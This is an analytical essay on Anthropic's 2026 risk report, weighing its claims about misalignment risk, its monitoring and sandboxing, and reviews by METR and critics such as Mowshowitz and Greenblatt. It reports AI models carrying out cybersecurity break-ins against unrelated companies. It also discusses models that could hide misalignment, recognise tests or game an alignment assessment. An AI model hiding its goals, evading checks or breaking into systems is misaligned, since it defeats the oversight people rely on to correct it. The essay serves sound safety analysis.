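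Claim 4 is that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. Anthropic gives similar reasons for this claim but is less confident in it. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

Claim 5 is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment. The main argument is a chain of four steps. A harmful model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then deal with the problem.

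Repeated attempts make detection more likely only if each one gives a fresh chance of catching the model. If each of 20 attempts has an independent 10% chance of exposing the model, the chance that at least one does is 88%. But if the first attempt goes unnoticed for a reason that applies to all the others, 20 attempts are no more likely to expose the model than one.

Claim 6 covers pervasive misalignment, where Anthropic considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is good enough. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because it would be hard to create undetected and few people would have a motive.

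### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Several of these arguments rely on Anthropic having looked for a problem and not found it. This counts as evidence only if Anthropic would probably have found the problem had it existed, and Claim 1 is the reason to think it would have.

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is severely misaligned, and its checks would expose 95% of such models. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. But if Claim 1 is false and the model can hide its misalignment from every check, the chance stays at 10% after a clean result.

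If the company is 90% sure of Claim 1, the chance of severe misalignment after a clean result is about 1.6%, nearly three times the figure for a company that takes Claim 1 for granted. Claim 1 is false in about 69% of the cases where a model is severely misaligned despite a clean result, because the checks remove most of the misaligned models that cannot hide.

This affects Claim 6, which is about how much harm Anthropic would prevent if pervasive misalignment existed. If oversight prevents half the harm from models that can't hide and none from models that can, it prevents only about 16% of the harm in these remaining cases. Mowshowitz makes the same objection qualitatively, arguing that pervasive misalignment that still exists must have gone undetected, so Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated it.

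The table works through what would happen to each claim if Claim 1 were false.

| Claim | What weakens | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Known misalignment does little harm | The belief that nothing worse lies behind the known misbehaviour | The evidence about the misbehaviour itself |
| 3: Pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The reassurance from earlier models, training and the alignment assessment | Reasons for thinking that training does not encourage harmful goals |
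| 4: Context-dependent misalignment does little harm | The same reassurance | The difficulty of causing a catastrophe even without being noticed |
| 5: Anthropic would probably prevent the harm | The step in which it detects at least one attempt | Barriers that work even if nobody suspects the model |
| 6: It might also prevent harm from pervasive misalignment | Almost everything that depends on detection | The same barriers |
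| 7: The list of pathways is good enough | The arguments that Anthropic would detect harm through each pathway | The list |
| 8: Engineered misalignment is a low risk | The argument that it would be difficult to hide | The shortage of people with a motive |

Anthropic accepts in the report that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1. This dependence was less prominent in its February *Risk Report* (2026), where the first claim was about prior expectations and the second was about the alignment assessment. Those prior expectations included an argument about what training gives models an incentive to do, and that kind of argument could hold even if Claim 1 failed.

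Barriers are the most useful of the safeguards that still work after an assumption fails. The August report lists security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems. Both can stop an action that nobody has recognised as harmful, so they limit h, the risk once an assumption has failed. But barriers also rely on assumptions. In the security tests, Anthropic had wrongly believed that its models were isolated from the internet.

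### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic supports Claim 7 by arguing that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that for each pathway it found, harm is unlikely or the company would detect and limit it. Mowshowitz finds the list of eight pathways useful but does not accept that ruling them out rules out all others.

His reason is that Anthropic prepared a response to each item on its own list, so the quality of those responses is a poor guide to how it would handle a surprise. Machine-learning researchers deal with a similar problem by testing models on held-out examples, which were not used in training, but Anthropic's eight pathways are closer to the training examples.

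The definition of misalignment may also leave out important hazards. According to Mowshowitz, most of the damage in the OpenAI failures that led up to the Hugging Face incident was incidental, and included corruption of the model training process. Such corruption could harm safety research as much as deliberate sabotage does. A complete list of the ways a misaligned model might cause harm could still omit harm from a careless one.

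The break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) don't fit the list well either, since none of the eight pathways is an attack on an unrelated company. Anthropic had no obligation to list them, because they caused no catastrophe, but they show that models can misbehave in ways a list of pathways doesn't anticipate.

One way to test whether a list of pathways is complete is to have a second team draw up its own without seeing the first. Suppose the first team lists eight pathways, the second lists nine, and six are on both lists. The second team has found three-quarters of the first team's pathways. If it found the same fraction of all pathways, there are about 12 in total (9 ÷ 0.75). The teams have found 11 between them, so about one is missing. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

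If only three pathways were on both lists, the estimated total would be 24, with ten still missing. Teams with similar training tend to think of the same pathways and overlook the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The method also can't show how dangerous the missing pathways are. But a small overlap would be a strong reason to reject Claim 7.

### The limitations that Anthropic lists

The report names four limitations of the misalignment argument:

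- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

All four are defeaters. The first challenges Claim 1 directly. The second is a reason to doubt that earlier models are a good guide to new ones. The third weakens the evidence for Claim 1, and the fourth challenges Claim 4. None concerns a missing pathway, although Claim 7 is among the hardest to support.

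Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of one of his objections but doesn't change its conclusion. Under Assurance 2.0, Anthropic would have to either resolve the doubt or record a decision to accept it, and listing a limitation does neither.

The report also includes a review by Claude. Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's models may have learned to do well in the alignment assessment without being better aligned in general. This objection is useful and shows that an AI reviewer can criticise its developer's argument, but a Claude model can't be an independent check on whether Claude models are hiding something.

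### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" and attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic thought its claims about the listed pathways still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. In terms of the bound ε + δh, its estimate of δ had risen while ε had stayed the same. Mowshowitz would have chosen "low" for the same reason even if he had found all the claims broadly convincing.

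The incidents gave Anthropic good reason to be less confident that it would notice problems. Mowshowitz asks whether a company that missed the break-ins until it searched its old records would catch the misbehaviour that its argument relies on it to catch.

The overall rating could not have stayed at "very low" in any case, because the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low" under Claim 8, and the overall risk must be at least as high as any risk it includes.

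### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from using its models to develop biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a news story for The Next Web, reports that Anthropic admitted in its August report that these classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded its verdict from February.

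The gap averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. The report appeared in mid-August 2026, so the 11-month gap must have begun by mid-September 2025, months before the February verdict. Any argument in February that assumed the filters covered every user was therefore already wrong.

More accurate filters would not have helped. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it receives, but 1% of dangerous requests never reach it. About 2% then get through, twice the share that tests of the filter would suggest. Even with a perfect filter, 1% would still get through. To catch this kind of fault, engineers could regularly send a harmless test request along every route to a model and confirm that the filter responds. They would need to identify those routes from records of actual traffic, because a design document may omit a forgotten route.

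Once people discover that an assumption has failed, its δ is 1 and the remaining risk is h. In this case, h depends mainly on who the contractors were and what they asked for. A company knows more about its contractors than about anonymous users, and the contractors are probably less likely to want a weapon. But one malicious contractor could be enough, so the large number of harmless exchanges is not very reassuring.

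### METR's reviews

METR, the independent evaluator to which Anthropic gave its incident transcripts, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since a pilot in 2025. In that pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave its strongest reassurance only for harms that would require a model to work reliably and unnoticed for a long time.

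METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, received written answers to its questions and interviewed staff. Anthropic also asked METR whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate.

METR was more critical of the reports in 2026. Anthropic argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. In a review of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect problems in a model that may recognise when it is being tested. The same doubt applies to the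 fourth argument for Claim 3.

METR gave the August report's misalignment section a lighter review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

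Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether each claim follows from the evidence and suggest why a claim may be false, but they can't easily tell whether the evidence is accurate. This is a serious limit here because Claim 1 depends on the details of Anthropic's tests, and Claim 5 depends on how its monitoring works in practice. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

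METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the section on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

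Anthropic's warning sign was AI progress reaching twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. In its August report, Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached this threshold, and it also reworded the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is acceptable, but expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold whenever crossing it looks harmless. He would prefer them to honour it even then, because a threshold is meant to settle the response in advance.

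The public can check little of the evidence on this point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the November review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

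METR agrees that the risk is low, but a second estimate based on separate evidence would be more reassuring. If Anthropic's records omitted something, as its first list of test runs with internet access did, METR could make the same mistake. It is also unclear how well these reviews would work if the risk were high and an unfavourable verdict could delay a valuable model, because a company that chooses its own reviewer might then prefer a lenient one.

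### Greenblatt's doubts about high-assurance safety cases

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases, argued that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if extremely capable AI arrives within about four years. He defines a high-assurance safety case as a thorough argument that a company is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests a standard of less than about a 0.25% chance over the company's lifetime.

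Greenblatt doubts that companies could protect their models against the best-resourced attackers in that time, or rule out scheming with enough confidence. He expects earlier AI systems to speed up this work, but probably not by enough. He also thinks a company without a high-assurance safety case would be unlikely to stop, because its competitors would carry on.

The August report suggests how demanding his standard is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 5% if Claim 1 were false. To keep the total below 0.25%, Anthropic would need at least 95% confidence in Claim 1, even if every other risk were zero. If the chance of catastrophe were 50% instead, Anthropic would need at least 99.5% confidence. Anthropic says only that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely".

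These figures are probably too high for the models of 2026, but the chance of catastrophe will tend to rise as models become more capable, and Claim 1 will become harder to defend. The standard also covers the company's whole lifetime. If Anthropic published two reports a year for ten years, the risk per reporting period would have to average at most 0.0125%.

Anthropic has since changed its policy in a way that fits Greenblatt's prediction. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned a commitment. Anthropic had committed to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk, even if other developers continued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

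One reply to Greenblatt is that he is forecasting what companies will do under competition, which doesn't show that the standard is wrong. A law that applied to every developer would also give them different incentives. AI has made some of the technical work much faster than it was in early 2025, as the Signal proofs showed, and similar methods could help protect model weights. Claim 1 is harder to support this way, because a more capable model may also be better at hiding.

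A company might also argue that stopping would achieve little because other developers would create similar risks anyway. The August report estimates both the absolute risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk the company adds beyond what other developers would create. The distinction matters to a company deciding whether to stop, but every developer could make the same argument, and the total risk could then become very high without any of them being responsible for much of it.

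A report can also be useful without meeting Greenblatt's standard. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming facts it did not have to reveal. The August report also contains the kind of evidence Greenblatt wants developers to collect, such as the admission about the missing filters.
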